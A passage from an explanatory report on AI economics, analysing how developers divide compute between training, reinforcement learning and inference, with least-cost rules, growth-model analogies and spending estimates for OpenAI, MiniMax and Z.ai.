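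He found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5. This is weaker support because he uses the gap to infer that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o3, then treats the result as fitting the pattern.

Such poor returns could still be worthwhile for a developer. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%, and the model then needs a third as many tokens. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought leading developers were close to this point, and that further gains would have to come mainly from inference.

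His comparison with pre-training is less well supported. He equates 100 times the pre-training compute with 1,000 times the inference compute, then squares the 1,000 to get a million times the reinforcement learning compute. He cites Jones for the first step, but the rate Jones published in 2021 implies 225 times the inference compute. Squaring that gives about 50,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, one-twentieth of his figure.

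Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence was too thin for strong conclusions. The slopes come from a few points on charts whose details outsiders cannot check, and describe early systems. Reinforcement learning then used such a small share of training compute that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI points to an experiment in which a better algorithm had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at a much smaller scale. If the slope for large models also doubled, ten times the reinforcement learning would improve performance as much as ten times the inference.

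Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice when a model can already solve a task given enough inference. Reinforcement learning can let a model solve tasks that it couldn't solve before with any amount of inference. These tasks tend to need long outputs, so users still pay for more inference.

Part of what reinforcement learning does is reduce the number of samples a model needs to produce a right answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on questions of fact. The trained models are clearly ahead with up to 64 samples per question, but the gap narrows as the number approaches 256. On many questions, the original models could already produce the right answer, but only in a small share of samples. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) similarly describes training and search as two ways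 of using compute to reach the same result.

Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. Generating and evaluating attempts takes 4N of the roughly 10N FLOP per token, so 40% of the compute is the same kind of work as serving users. The share of chip time is higher because generation uses chips less efficiently. If chips reach 10% of their peak rate when generating and 50% otherwise, generation alone takes 56% of the time. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a learned verifier that scores intermediate steps adds more inference.

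DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took this furthest. According to Forethought, two copies of a network played 25,000 games of Go, each using thousands of calls to the network to search for good moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process with the improved network. All of this counts as training compute, but a developer could run much of it on chips that had been serving users.

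### Why the rate differs by task

Extra inference helps most where a long calculation leads to the answer or where answers are easy to check. Villalobos and Atkinson expected it to reduce the training compute needed by about one order of magnitude on most language tasks, two on tasks that divide into steps, and three or four where a program can check many attempts. The first estimate excludes tasks that depend on specific facts, since a model can't deduce a person's date of birth the way it can work through an equation it has never seen. Sampling may bring up a fact that the model rarely recalls, as in *Beyond Reasoning*, but somebody still has to recognise it as correct.

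Difficulty also matters within a single kind of task. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) asked five reasoning models to add lists of numbers. The chance of a correct sum fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list, with a characteristic length of 26 numbers for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and 364 for the largest (70 billion). Larger models did not consistently use fewer tokens on the sums they got right.

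A simplified calculation shows how the trade between training and run-time compute depends on the length of the list. It assumes that success follows the exponential alone, all lists of the same length are equally hard, both models use the same number of tokens per attempt, and checking takes no compute. For a list of 50 numbers, the small model needs about seven attempts on average and the large one slightly more than one. Each of the small model's attempts uses a forty-seventh as much compute, so it needs an eighth as much in total. For a list of 300 numbers, the small model needs about 86,000 attempts on average and the large one 2.3, so the small model needs 800 times as much compute in total.

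Ruiloba Portilla found a similar difference between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model, which used nine times the training compute, gained about five times as much per extra token on a scientific programming test. On tau2-bench, which was easier for both, the smaller model gained more.

The rate also worsens towards the ends of the curve. With too little training, a model's chance of success may be so close to zero that no practical number of attempts helps. If the verifier makes mistakes, more samples also include more wrong answers that look right, and accuracy stops rising. At the other end, a program can't draw less than one sample or search less than one position, so once it reaches that minimum, more training can't reduce inference any further. In Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson found that weak agents needed a little over 1.6 OOM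 of inference to replace one of training. Near perfect play, 1.1 OOM replaced 1.6, and at perfect play there was no trade-off.

### How training raises the return to inference

An exchange rate treats training and inference as substitutes, but better training can also make each extra attempt more valuable. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, shows this in a model simple enough to solve with algebra. It trains only a linear layer on top of fixed features. Each example has its own difficulty, which is how widely its target values scatter, and a few examples are extremely hard. The share of examples still unsolved after k attempts falls approximately as:

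k^(−b), where b is the smaller of β and γ

The limit β depends only on how common very hard examples are. The limit γ rises as the trained model's average squared error falls. A poorly trained model is far off even on many examples that are not very hard, so repeated attempts rarely succeed. As training reduces the error, attempts become more productive until b reaches β. Cutting failures to a hundredth takes 100 times as many attempts when b is 1 and ten times as many when b is 2.

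The budget is therefore best spent on training until b is close to β, and on attempts after that. While b is still rising, a calculation that holds b fixed underestimates the value of training.

Levi tested the idea on images whose labels people disagree about, and on a small language model trained on up to 6,309 school mathematics solutions from a larger model. In both cases b rose with training and then levelled off. Both tests were small, and the theory assumes a perfect verifier. It also treats β as fixed, although a stronger model might find an easier way to solve a problem.

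Ord compared two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model 3.7, which was probably derived from it. Reinforcement learning improved results somewhat for reasoning chains of equal length, but most of the gain came from enabling the model to make good use of chains about 30 times as long. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports that a model's pre-training loss, measured before reinforcement learning, strongly predicts how often its first attempt succeeds afterwards. A fixed exchange rate between training and inference compute can therefore describe a small shift fairly well but mislead about a large one, because cutting training also makes inference less productive.

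### One problem or every query

The exchange rate applies to a single question, so the total extra compute depends on how many questions receive it. Villalobos and Atkinson give the example of 300 million people who each send one query of 1,000 tokens a day to a model the size of GPT-3. Over a year the model would process 110 trillion tokens, which would take about ten times as much compute as training it on 3.5 trillion tokens.

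Using ten times the inference compute on one of these queries adds less than a billionth of the model's training compute. Doing this for one query in a hundred adds about as much compute as the whole training run, and doing it for every query adds 94 times the training compute.

The developer could train a better model instead. At the rate implied by the GPQA token counts, using ten times the tokens improves results as much as using seven times the training compute. If the developer divides the increase in training compute evenly between model size and data, the new model is 2.7 times as large and uses 2.7 times as much compute per token. The extra training and the extra compute for running the larger model together come to about 24 times the original training compute. More training therefore takes less compute than more inference if over a quarter of the queries need the improvement, and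 takes more if fewer do.

A developer can therefore use 1,000 times the usual compute on an important proof or research problem while using the normal amount on ordinary questions. Using that much on every task would sharply reduce how many tasks the available chips could handle. Forethought notes that with 100 times the inference compute per task, a newly trained model can do only 1% as many tasks at once.

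The extra cost also shrinks over time. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, the cost of a tenfold increase in inference falls to that of the original answer in 12 to 17 months. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took o4-mini 43 million tokens in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 did it with 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Progress on ordinary work may be slower, since distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

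## What split does the least-cost calculation recommend?

The exchange rate between training and inference compute determines which mix of the two costs least. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, calculated this mix in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (Epoch AI, 2024) and concluded that developers should use similar amounts of compute for each.

Erdil started by asking why training a large model seemed to take about as much compute as serving users for a year, when one amount could have been far larger than the other. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Large models at the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and a token takes three times as much compute in training as in inference. If the models were of similar size, training one therefore took about as much compute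 as generating 30 trillion tokens for users.

### The parity rule

Let T be the compute used to train a model and I the compute used to run it over its whole life. Suppose that b OOMs of extra training compute replace a OOMs of inference compute with no change in quality. A shift of size s towards training then changes the total to:

T × 10^(bs) + I × 10^(−as)

If T and I already give the lowest possible total, a tiny shift in either direction must leave it unchanged. The derivative with respect to s is therefore zero at s = 0, which gives b × T = a × I, and so:

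training share = T/(T + I) = a/(a + b)

The exchange rate, a/b, is the percentage of inference compute saved by using 1% more training compute. At a rate of one, half the compute should go to training. At a rate of two, adding training compute is worthwhile until training uses twice as much compute as inference, or two-thirds of the total.

Erdil's first example uses a rate of one, so ten times the training compute lets a developer cut inference compute to a tenth without lowering quality. The developer starts with 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. After the change, it uses 10 zettaFLOP for each, and the total falls from 101 to 20.

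In his second example, the rate is two and the developer has 300 zettaFLOP. If the developer starts with 150 for each use, it can raise training compute by 0.1 OOM, to 189, and cut inference compute by 0.2 OOM, to 95. The total falls to about 283. If the developer starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same shift raises the total to 315, and the opposite shift raises it to 317. The split of 200 to 100 uses the least compute for the quality it provides.

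The next table applies the rule to other rates, including average rates that Villalobos and Atkinson measured and the one Jones found in Hex. The last column gives the extra compute a developer would use by splitting evenly instead.

| Exchange rate | Example | Least-cost training share | Extra compute with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | – | 10% | 44% |
| 0.6 | Overtraining | 38% | 3% |
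| 1 | – | 50% | 0% |
| 1.2 | Search in Hex | 55% | 0.4% |
| 1.45 | Sampling, costly checking | 59% | 2% |
| 2 | Sampling, cheap checking | 67% | 6% |
| 9 | – | 90% | 44% |

The training share stays between 10% and 90% unless the exchange rate is below one-ninth or above nine, and none of the measured averages is close to either limit. Getting the rate slightly wrong also wastes little compute. A developer who splits compute evenly when the true rate is two uses only 6% more than necessary.

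### The rate near the chosen point

The derivation considers only tiny shifts, so the trade-off doesn't have to hold over many orders of magnitude. Erdil points out that *a* can be the local rate, meaning the percentage of inference compute that 1% more training compute saves at the developer's current position. This makes the rule more general but less useful for prediction, because the local rate can change as the developer's position changes.

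Overtraining is an example. In the earlier calculation with the corrected Chinchilla constants, a developer wanted the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model at the lowest lifetime compute. Training's share of that compute is 75% if the model will serve 2 trillion tokens, 54% at 9 trillion, 36% at 41 trillion and 20% at 360 trillion. As the model shrinks, each further cut in its size requires more extra data, so the local rate falls from about 3 to 0.25. The training share drops below 10% at around 4 quadrillion served tokens, where a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 150 trillion tokens uses the least lifetime compute.

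Erdil thinks the most plausible way for his conclusion to be wrong is that the trade-off runs out too soon. Suppose the rate is one, so that ten times more training compute cuts inference compute tenfold, but the trade-off ends after a single order of magnitude. A developer who starts with 1 zettaFLOP for training and 10,000 for inference can move to 10 and 1,000 but can't reduce the total any further. Training is then still only about 1% of the total. Erdil replies that developers can combine several techniques and may discover new ones that extend the range, but he leaves open whether they will. *GATE* caps how far extra inference can replace training.

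The local rate can also understate the value of training if, as in Levi's model, training makes further inference more productive.

The rule also takes the model's quality and number of users as given, although a developer chooses quality partly to attract users. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a monopolist that chooses a model's size, its training data and how many tokens to sell, and whose users pay more per token for a better model. A profit-maximising firm still wants to provide its chosen quality and volume at the lowest cost, so the parity rule holds wherever the firm can trade training for inference smoothly.

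Hao and Merrill's firm saves nothing by overtraining, because their model assumes that more data without more parameters does not improve quality. They calculate an elasticity of substitution between parameters and data of about 0.76 under the Chinchilla formula, which makes the two complements, and simplify it to zero. The firm enlarges its model until the extra revenue from 1% more parameters and 1% more data equals 2% of its training cost plus 1% of its inference cost. Its split therefore depends on how much users will pay for quality, which Erdil's calculation leaves out.

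### Uncertain demand and short-lived models

A developer has to decide how much to train a model before knowing how many people will use it. In the lifetime cost formula from *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), inference cost rises in proportion to use, so a developer who cares only about average cost needs to know only average demand.

The overtrained 35-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper than the 70-billion one after serving 2.5 trillion tokens. If the developer expects a 30% chance of serving 10 trillion tokens and a 70% chance of serving 0.5 trillion, average demand is 3.35 trillion, which is above the break-even point. The smaller model is therefore cheaper on average, even though it has a 70% chance of costing more.

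Erdil acknowledges that he assumed perfect foresight, but expects training and inference to remain of similar size without it. Suppose the exchange rate is one and a developer plans for equal amounts of training and inference compute. If the model gets three times the expected use, lifetime compute is 15% higher than with a correct forecast. With ten times the expected use, it is 74% higher, and training is 9% of the total, which is outside the 10% to 90% range even though the developer followed the rule when planning.

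Developers seem to have made a mistake of this kind with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Erdil argues that demand probably far exceeded what they had expected, and that they responded with smaller models trained on more data. He estimates from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, though he warns that the GPT-4o figure could be off by a factor of two. Besides demand, his explanations for the smaller models are distillation, the move to the Chinchilla rule, longer reasoning and synthetic data.

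Competition makes demand harder to predict because it can end a model's useful life within months. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts GPT-5's time as OpenAI's leading model at four months. A shorter life reduces the amount of compute worth using but doesn't change the recommended share for training. If a model's life is halved, it serves half as many tokens. At an exchange rate of one, the least-cost plan then uses 29% less compute for training and for inference, and each token takes 41% more compute because the model was trained less.

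Some models never reach users. In an April 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope suggested that developers should reduce their forecast of inference to account for this. If half of all models fail, a developer following the rule at a rate of one should train each model with half the compute that a successful model will use in inference. The developer trains two models for every success, so total training compute still equals total inference compute.

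### Chip time and prices

A FLOP of inference takes more chip time than a FLOP of training, because chips wait for memory when they generate text. Erdil mentions this memory bandwidth limit as a less important factor and leaves it out. Including it only requires measuring compute by its cost instead of in FLOP. A developer should minimise total cost, so at an exchange rate of one, it should spend the same amount on training and inference.

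Pope assumes that chips are about 30% as efficient at generating text as they are at training. Each generated token needs a third of the compute of a training token, but at a third of the efficiency, it takes about as much chip time. For training and generation to cost the same, a model should therefore serve roughly as many tokens as it trained on, whereas equal FLOP would mean three times as many.

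Pope then guesses that a leading model serves 50 million tokens a second for two months, or about 200 trillion tokens. If it has 100 billion active parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, it used about 100 times the data that the Chinchilla rule recommends. But overtraining has diminishing returns. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a dense model of this size should train on 200 trillion tokens only if it will serve about 900 trillion, even with Pope's allowance for efficiency. The formula is unreliable so far outside the range of the original experiments, but it suggests that equal spending would put too much into training here unless the developer has other ways to cut inference costs.

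Pope's general heuristic is that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum tends to be lowest where they are equal. This is exact for x and 1/x, but the sum of x and 1/x² is lowest when x is twice 1/x². Pope extends the heuristic to three uses of compute, giving a third of spending each to pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, proposed half for inference and a quarter for each kind of training, Pope accepted that as equally valid.

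Which of those two splits costs least depends on the exchange rates. Equal thirds cost least if 1% more compute improves quality by the same amount in all three uses. Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI questions, implies an exchange rate of 0.5 against inference, so with pre-training held fixed, reinforcement learning should use half as much compute as inference.

Another factor that Erdil names but doesn't model is that compute gets cheaper between training and use. Hao and Merrill use a trend in which the number of FLOP a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year. If a model serves its average token six months after training, a dollar spent on inference buys 17% more computation than a dollar spent on training. Equal spending would then put 54% of the FLOP into inference, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the exchange rate.

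### Research experiments and yearly accounts

Erdil's two categories omit experiment compute, which developers use for research runs other than a released model's final training. Suppose a developer uses 50 zettaFLOP to train a model, 50 to run it and 100 on experiments. The split between training and running the model satisfies the rule, but the developer uses only a quarter of its compute to serve users.

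Experiments can help several models, and Sevilla and colleagues found no clean way to assign GPT-5 its share. They had to decide, for example, whether to include work on the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3, and how to treat failed experiments. As an illustration, they counted the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. They separately estimated that inference cost about $4 billion during GPT-5's four months as the leading model. The two amounts are close, but counting a longer period of research would have raised the first.

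Erdil derived the split that would minimise a developer's costs, but later writers sometimes treat his result as a description of actual practice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites him for the claim that a model's lifetime inference compute is generally within one order of magnitude of its training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson wrote in 2023 that lifetime inference compute often greatly exceeds training compute. Both claims could have been accurate when written if developers moved towards the least-cost split in between, but Erdil's derivation is not evidence that they did.

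Company accounts can't settle this directly, because they cover a single year and the rule applies to a model's whole life. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave an example with invented round numbers. A company spends $1 billion to train a model one year, then $1 billion to run it and $10 billion to train its successor the next. Over the first model's life, spending is split evenly between training and running it, yet training takes 91% of the company's compute spending in the second year.

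More generally, suppose a company splits its spending on each model evenly between training it and running it over its lifetime, and training budgets grow by a factor g from one model to the next. While the company runs one model and trains its successor, training takes g/(1 + g) of spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If training budgets grow at the same rates and a new model arrives every year, training takes 80% of spending at Anthropic and 75% at OpenAI. With a new model every four months, budgets grow less between models, and the shares fall to 61% and 59%.

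Amodei also expects the long-run training share to lie between 10% and 90%, but for a different reason. He assumes that a model's quality rises with the logarithm of its training compute. Raising the training share from 50% to 70% makes the training budget only 1.4 times as large, which improves the model slightly but takes away two-fifths of the compute that serves customers. However, a company that trains nothing soon loses its customers to better models.

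Amodei adds that in any given year, customer demand determines the split more than the developer's plans do. A developer orders data centres well before it knows how much its customers will use. If they use less than it forecast, the spare chips go to research, and if they use more, research gets fewer chips than planned.

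## How does the split resemble the choice between research and production?

The least-cost rule applies to one model at a time and takes its quality and amount of use as given. A choice over many years must also account for how training done now can make inference more productive for as long as the result stays useful. Economists have long studied a similar choice between having people look for new ideas and having them make goods with existing ones.

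### Researchers and production workers

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, started from the difference between designs, which are non-rival like a model's weights, and a skill such as the ability to add, which belongs to one person.

In his example, 10,000 hours of engineering yield a design for a 20-megabyte disk drive, and a factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output without more engineering. If the firm also doubles the engineering hours and gets a 30-megabyte design, the two factories make 6 million megabytes, which is three times the original output from twice the inputs.

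Romer's model economy divides its skilled workers between research and production. With R researchers and A existing designs, research yields:

new designs per year = δ × R × A

The constant δ measures how productive researchers are, and A appears because they learn from earlier designs. People move between research and production until both pay the same. Production workers earn money from goods made now, while researchers earn what a firm will pay for a new design, which is the discounted value of its future profits. A higher interest rate lowers that value, so fewer people do research.

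Romer expects a market to do too little research because inventors earn nothing when later researchers learn from their designs, and because a firm that sells a product based on a design captures only part of the product's value to society. For example, suppose that skilled workers, other labour and capital each account for a third of output, that the number of designs would grow by 10% a year if every skilled worker did research, and that people discount the future at 5% a year and value each doubling of consumption equally. By Romer's formulas, the market would then put 10% of skilled workers into research, while a planner who maximises welfare would put in 75%. Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring The Social Return To R&D*, estimated conservatively that the best level of research spending is at least two to four times the actual level.

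Romer's equation also implies that doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate of designs. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this kind of prediction. In a later chapter, *Growth and Ideas*, Jones uses a more general equation:

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

Here ν is a constant, λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. If φ is below one, the long-run growth rate of ideas is λ/(1 − φ) times the population growth rate. Moving more people into research raises the level of output per person but not its long-run growth rate.

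In Jones's model, the share of workers in research is best when one more worker would add as much in research as in production. This share is higher when ideas have a larger effect on output or grow faster, and lower when the interest rate is higher.

### Increasing returns from copying models

*GATE* compares training to research and development, because both have a fixed cost and produce something non-rival. Inference then corresponds to production. AI also blurs Romer's contrast between non-rival designs and rival skills, because an AI model's skills are non-rival.

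Erdil and Besiroglu worked out what this implies for output in an essay for Epoch AI. They assume that running twice as many copies of a model doubles output. They also assume a constant exchange rate h, so that ten times the training compute replaces 10^h times the inference compute. With training compute T and inference compute I, the two assumptions allow only one form:

output = constant × T^h × I

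Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+h), which is four when h is one. Villalobos and Atkinson measured average exchange rates of 0.6 to 2, which give a factor between three and eight.

The argument holds even if training and inference can replace each other only over a few orders of magnitude, because it requires a smaller range than that. Suppose h is one and a developer starts with one unit of each kind of compute. Raising inference to four units quadruples output. The developer can then halve inference and double training without changing output, which leaves two units of each. The ratio of training to inference stays between a quarter and one throughout, and the developer can repeat the steps from the new position.

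Epoch AI notes that repeatedly doubling training can't keep reducing the compute per token indefinitely, because it would eventually fall below one FLOP. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 11 orders of magnitude more than one FLOP per token, but the gains on most tasks will probably stop long before that limit, when more training no longer improves the result.

The assumption about copies is also doubtful for the economy as a whole, because any tasks that people still do would limit output. And falling prices could make a developer's revenue grow more slowly than the amount of work its models do.

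In the essay's simulated economy, AI workers make chips, chips never wear out, and all output goes into more chips, half for training and half for inference. If h is one and the economy starts with one unit of chips and one of accumulated training compute, solving the equations gives an infinite number of chips after about 3.1 units of time. Each doubling of the chip stock eventually raises the growth rate by about 41%, so doublings take less and less time. Depreciation, shortages of other inputs or an end to the gains from training would prevent the number of chips from becoming infinite.

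*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that standard growth models predict a large acceleration even without increasing returns, if AI can replace human labour at realistic cost. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, and the paper does not strongly endorse the result because of the many simplifications involved.

### The best share in a growing economy

The same production function can show how the split should change over time. The model below, made for this text as an illustration, is a special case of the one in Jones's *Growth and Ideas*, without physical capital, duplicated research or any effect of old ideas on the search for new ones.

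Let C_T be the training compute accumulated so far, and suppose the economy does C_T^h × I units of work. Total compute K grows at a continuous rate g, and a planner assigns a share s of it to training. The planner has logarithmic utility, so each 1% increase in work is worth the same, and discounts the future at rate r.

Moving one FLOP from inference to training today reduces the logarithm of current work by 1/((1 − s)K). It also raises C_T permanently. The gain at any later date is h/C_T, which shrinks at rate g as the stock grows and counts for less at rate r because it comes later. Its total present value is h/(C_T × (r + g)). At the best split, the loss equals the gain:

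1/((1 − s)K) = h/(C_T × (r + g))

With a constant share, the stock grows at the same rate as total compute, so C_T = sK/g. Substituting this gives:

s = hg/(r + (1 + h)g)

The table applies the formula with a discount rate of 5%.

| Growth rate g | Compute after a year (now = 1) | Training share, h = 1 | Training share, h = 2 | Accumulated training, in years at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
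| 1 | 2.7 | 49% | 66% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 40% | 57% | 10 |
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 22% | 36% | 50 |

The last column helps explain why the share falls. When g is 1, adding 1% to the accumulated training takes 1% of a year's training compute. When g is 0.02, it takes 50%, which is 50 times as much relative to current training. The benefit lasts longer because later training overtakes it more slowly, but after discounting it is worth only 15 times as much.

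A planner with no discounting would value the longer-lasting benefit 50 times as much, exactly matching the higher cost. As r approaches zero, the share approaches h/(1 + h) at any positive growth rate, which is the share under the least-cost rule. r and g affect the share only through their ratio, so very fast growth has the same effect as a very low discount rate. With compute growing fourfold a year, the share is 49% when h is one.

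In these formulas, g is the growth rate of effective compute. If the number of chips stopped growing but algorithmic progress still halved the compute needed for a given result every 16 months, g would be 0.52 and the training share would be 48%. The share falls substantially only if algorithmic progress slows as well.

The formula gives the share after the economy has adjusted to a constant growth rate. If growth suddenly drops from 1 to 0.02 with h at one, the best share first jumps from 49% to about 77%. This is because accumulated training then equals only half a year's total compute, compared with 11 years' worth in the new steady state, and later training will no longer quickly exceed what the planner adds now. The share takes about eight years to return to 49% and then declines towards 22%. If growth slowed gradually enough, the share would stay close to the formula's value throughout.

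The training share also depends on the assumption of logarithmic utility, which values every doubling of work equally. If each doubling is instead worth half as much as the previous one, a planner in a fast-growing economy has less reason to give up work now to benefit a much richer future. With g and h both equal to one, the training share falls from 49% to 25%, and it no longer approaches the least-cost share as r goes to zero.

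### Where models differ from ideas

Romer's equations rule out obsolescence, because a new product never replaces an old one. AI models lose their value much faster than that. If trained capability decays at rate d, the same derivation holds with g + d in place of g:

s = h(g + d)/(r + (1 + h)(g + d))

When h is one and compute grows at a rate of 0.02, a decay rate of 0.5 raises the training share from 22% to 48%. At a growth rate of 1, the same decay hardly changes the share, which is already close to its limit of 50%.

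The right decay rate, d, depends on who makes the choice. A model's weights don't wear out, although its knowledge of current events becomes dated. A firm can lose most of a model's revenue within months when a competitor releases a better one, even though the old model is as capable as before. The firm should count that loss in d, but a planner for the whole economy should not.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes another way a lead can become less valuable. It compares a developer whose compute grows 3.6-fold a year with someone who always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the leader's extra compute brings diminishing returns, so the gap between their models' losses eventually narrows. A small gap in loss could still matter on difficult tasks.

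Another difference is that a new training run may start from scratch, whereas researchers build on earlier discoveries. Developers do accumulate knowledge from experiments, but the compute used to train an old model may contribute nothing to its successor. *GATE* nevertheless adds all training compute together, partly because the most recent training makes up most of the total when budgets grow exponentially. If budgets quadruple each year, the last year accounts for 75% of the total. If they grow by 2% a year, it accounts for only 2%, so the simplification is least reliable when the formula recommends a small training share.

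Suppose instead that a developer trains each model for a year, uses it for the next year and then discards it. With h equal to one and a 5% discount rate, the planner should put 49% of each year's compute into training, whatever the growth rate. The fall to 22% therefore depends on training accumulating from one model to the next.

In this version, the planner's choice also differs from the least-cost rule. With fourfold growth, a model gets about four times as much compute for inference as it got for training, because the economy has much more compute by the time the model is in use. The least-cost rule would give it equal amounts, and training would then take 80% of compute in any given year. That rule treats a FLOP this year the same as a FLOP next year, which suits a firm that can borrow money and rent chips at a steady price, but not a whole economy, which can't use next year's chips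 today.

Private ownership creates another difference. In Romer's model, a patent stops others from making a product but lets every researcher learn from its design. Developers can keep both their weights and their methods secret, so several firms may train similar models. If five firms each have a fifth of the compute and h is one, together they do a fifth of the work they could do if they pooled their compute to train and run one model. The separate models may suit different users, which would reduce this loss.

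*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes how the large fixed cost of training pushes the market towards fewer developers. A new firm needs many customers before its average cost can match an established firm's. A single developer avoids duplicated training but can charge high prices, so the model may be used too little.

It is unclear whether private developers train too little, as Romer's argument about research suggests, or too much. Hao and Merrill model a profit-maximising monopolist and find that, under most of their assumptions about demand, a trend of fivefold annual growth in training compute is faster than would maximise profit. The trend fits their model only if the price users will pay for more tokens barely falls as quality improves. Competition could also explain the fast growth, since a firm that trains a better model can take customers from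 its rivals, which a monopolist does not have.

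## How do AI developers divide their compute in practice?

Under the least-cost rule, a developer uses similar amounts of compute to train a model and to run it. Few developers publish how they divide their compute in practice. The best evidence comes from leaked investor documents, stock-market filings, and outside estimates of what training runs cost. That evidence is most detailed for OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

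### Final training runs and the research before them

Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of research and development (R&D) compute goes to final runs. They had reliable totals for MiniMax and Z.ai because both companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

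Those totals are in dollars, whereas outsiders usually estimate the size of a training run in FLOP. Denain and Wu converted FLOP to dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The Nvidia H800 has a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and its utilisation is the fraction of that rate it achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. The cost would be $1.2 million at 35% and $1.50, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3.00.

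For reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently, the article gives a utilization rate of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning costs about $6 million at the geometric mean of the first range and $18 million at that of the second. The difference matters most for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

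Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. In each run, they used the same price and utilisation for every model, since market conditions affect all the models together. They also compared each period's spending with models released about three months later, because a developer pays for the research before the release.

By these estimates, final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, and 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

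MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its disclosed total covers only fees to outside compute providers and omits research on its own hardware.

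Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

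### OpenAI

The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from documents it gave investors that September, which journalists later saw. They include a projection for the last three months of the year. According to Epoch AI, the figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years", meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI guessed that the cost was spread over two years and therefore counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024.

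It is unclear how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combines them as R&D, which accounts for $5 billion of $6.8 billion, or 74%. The guess about amortisation makes little difference, since the share would be 77% if OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, the largest final run, from the number of chips and the training time instead of from FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of these ranges implies a cost of about $390 million, roughly four-fifths of OpenAI's estimated spending on final runs. A single large run can therefore account for most of a year's estimated spending on final runs, and moving its release by a few months could change that estimate substantially.

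The $1.8 billion for inference probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks this spending was significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own inference cost. If the two were equal, R&D would have accounted for 58% of all compute spending on OpenAI's models.

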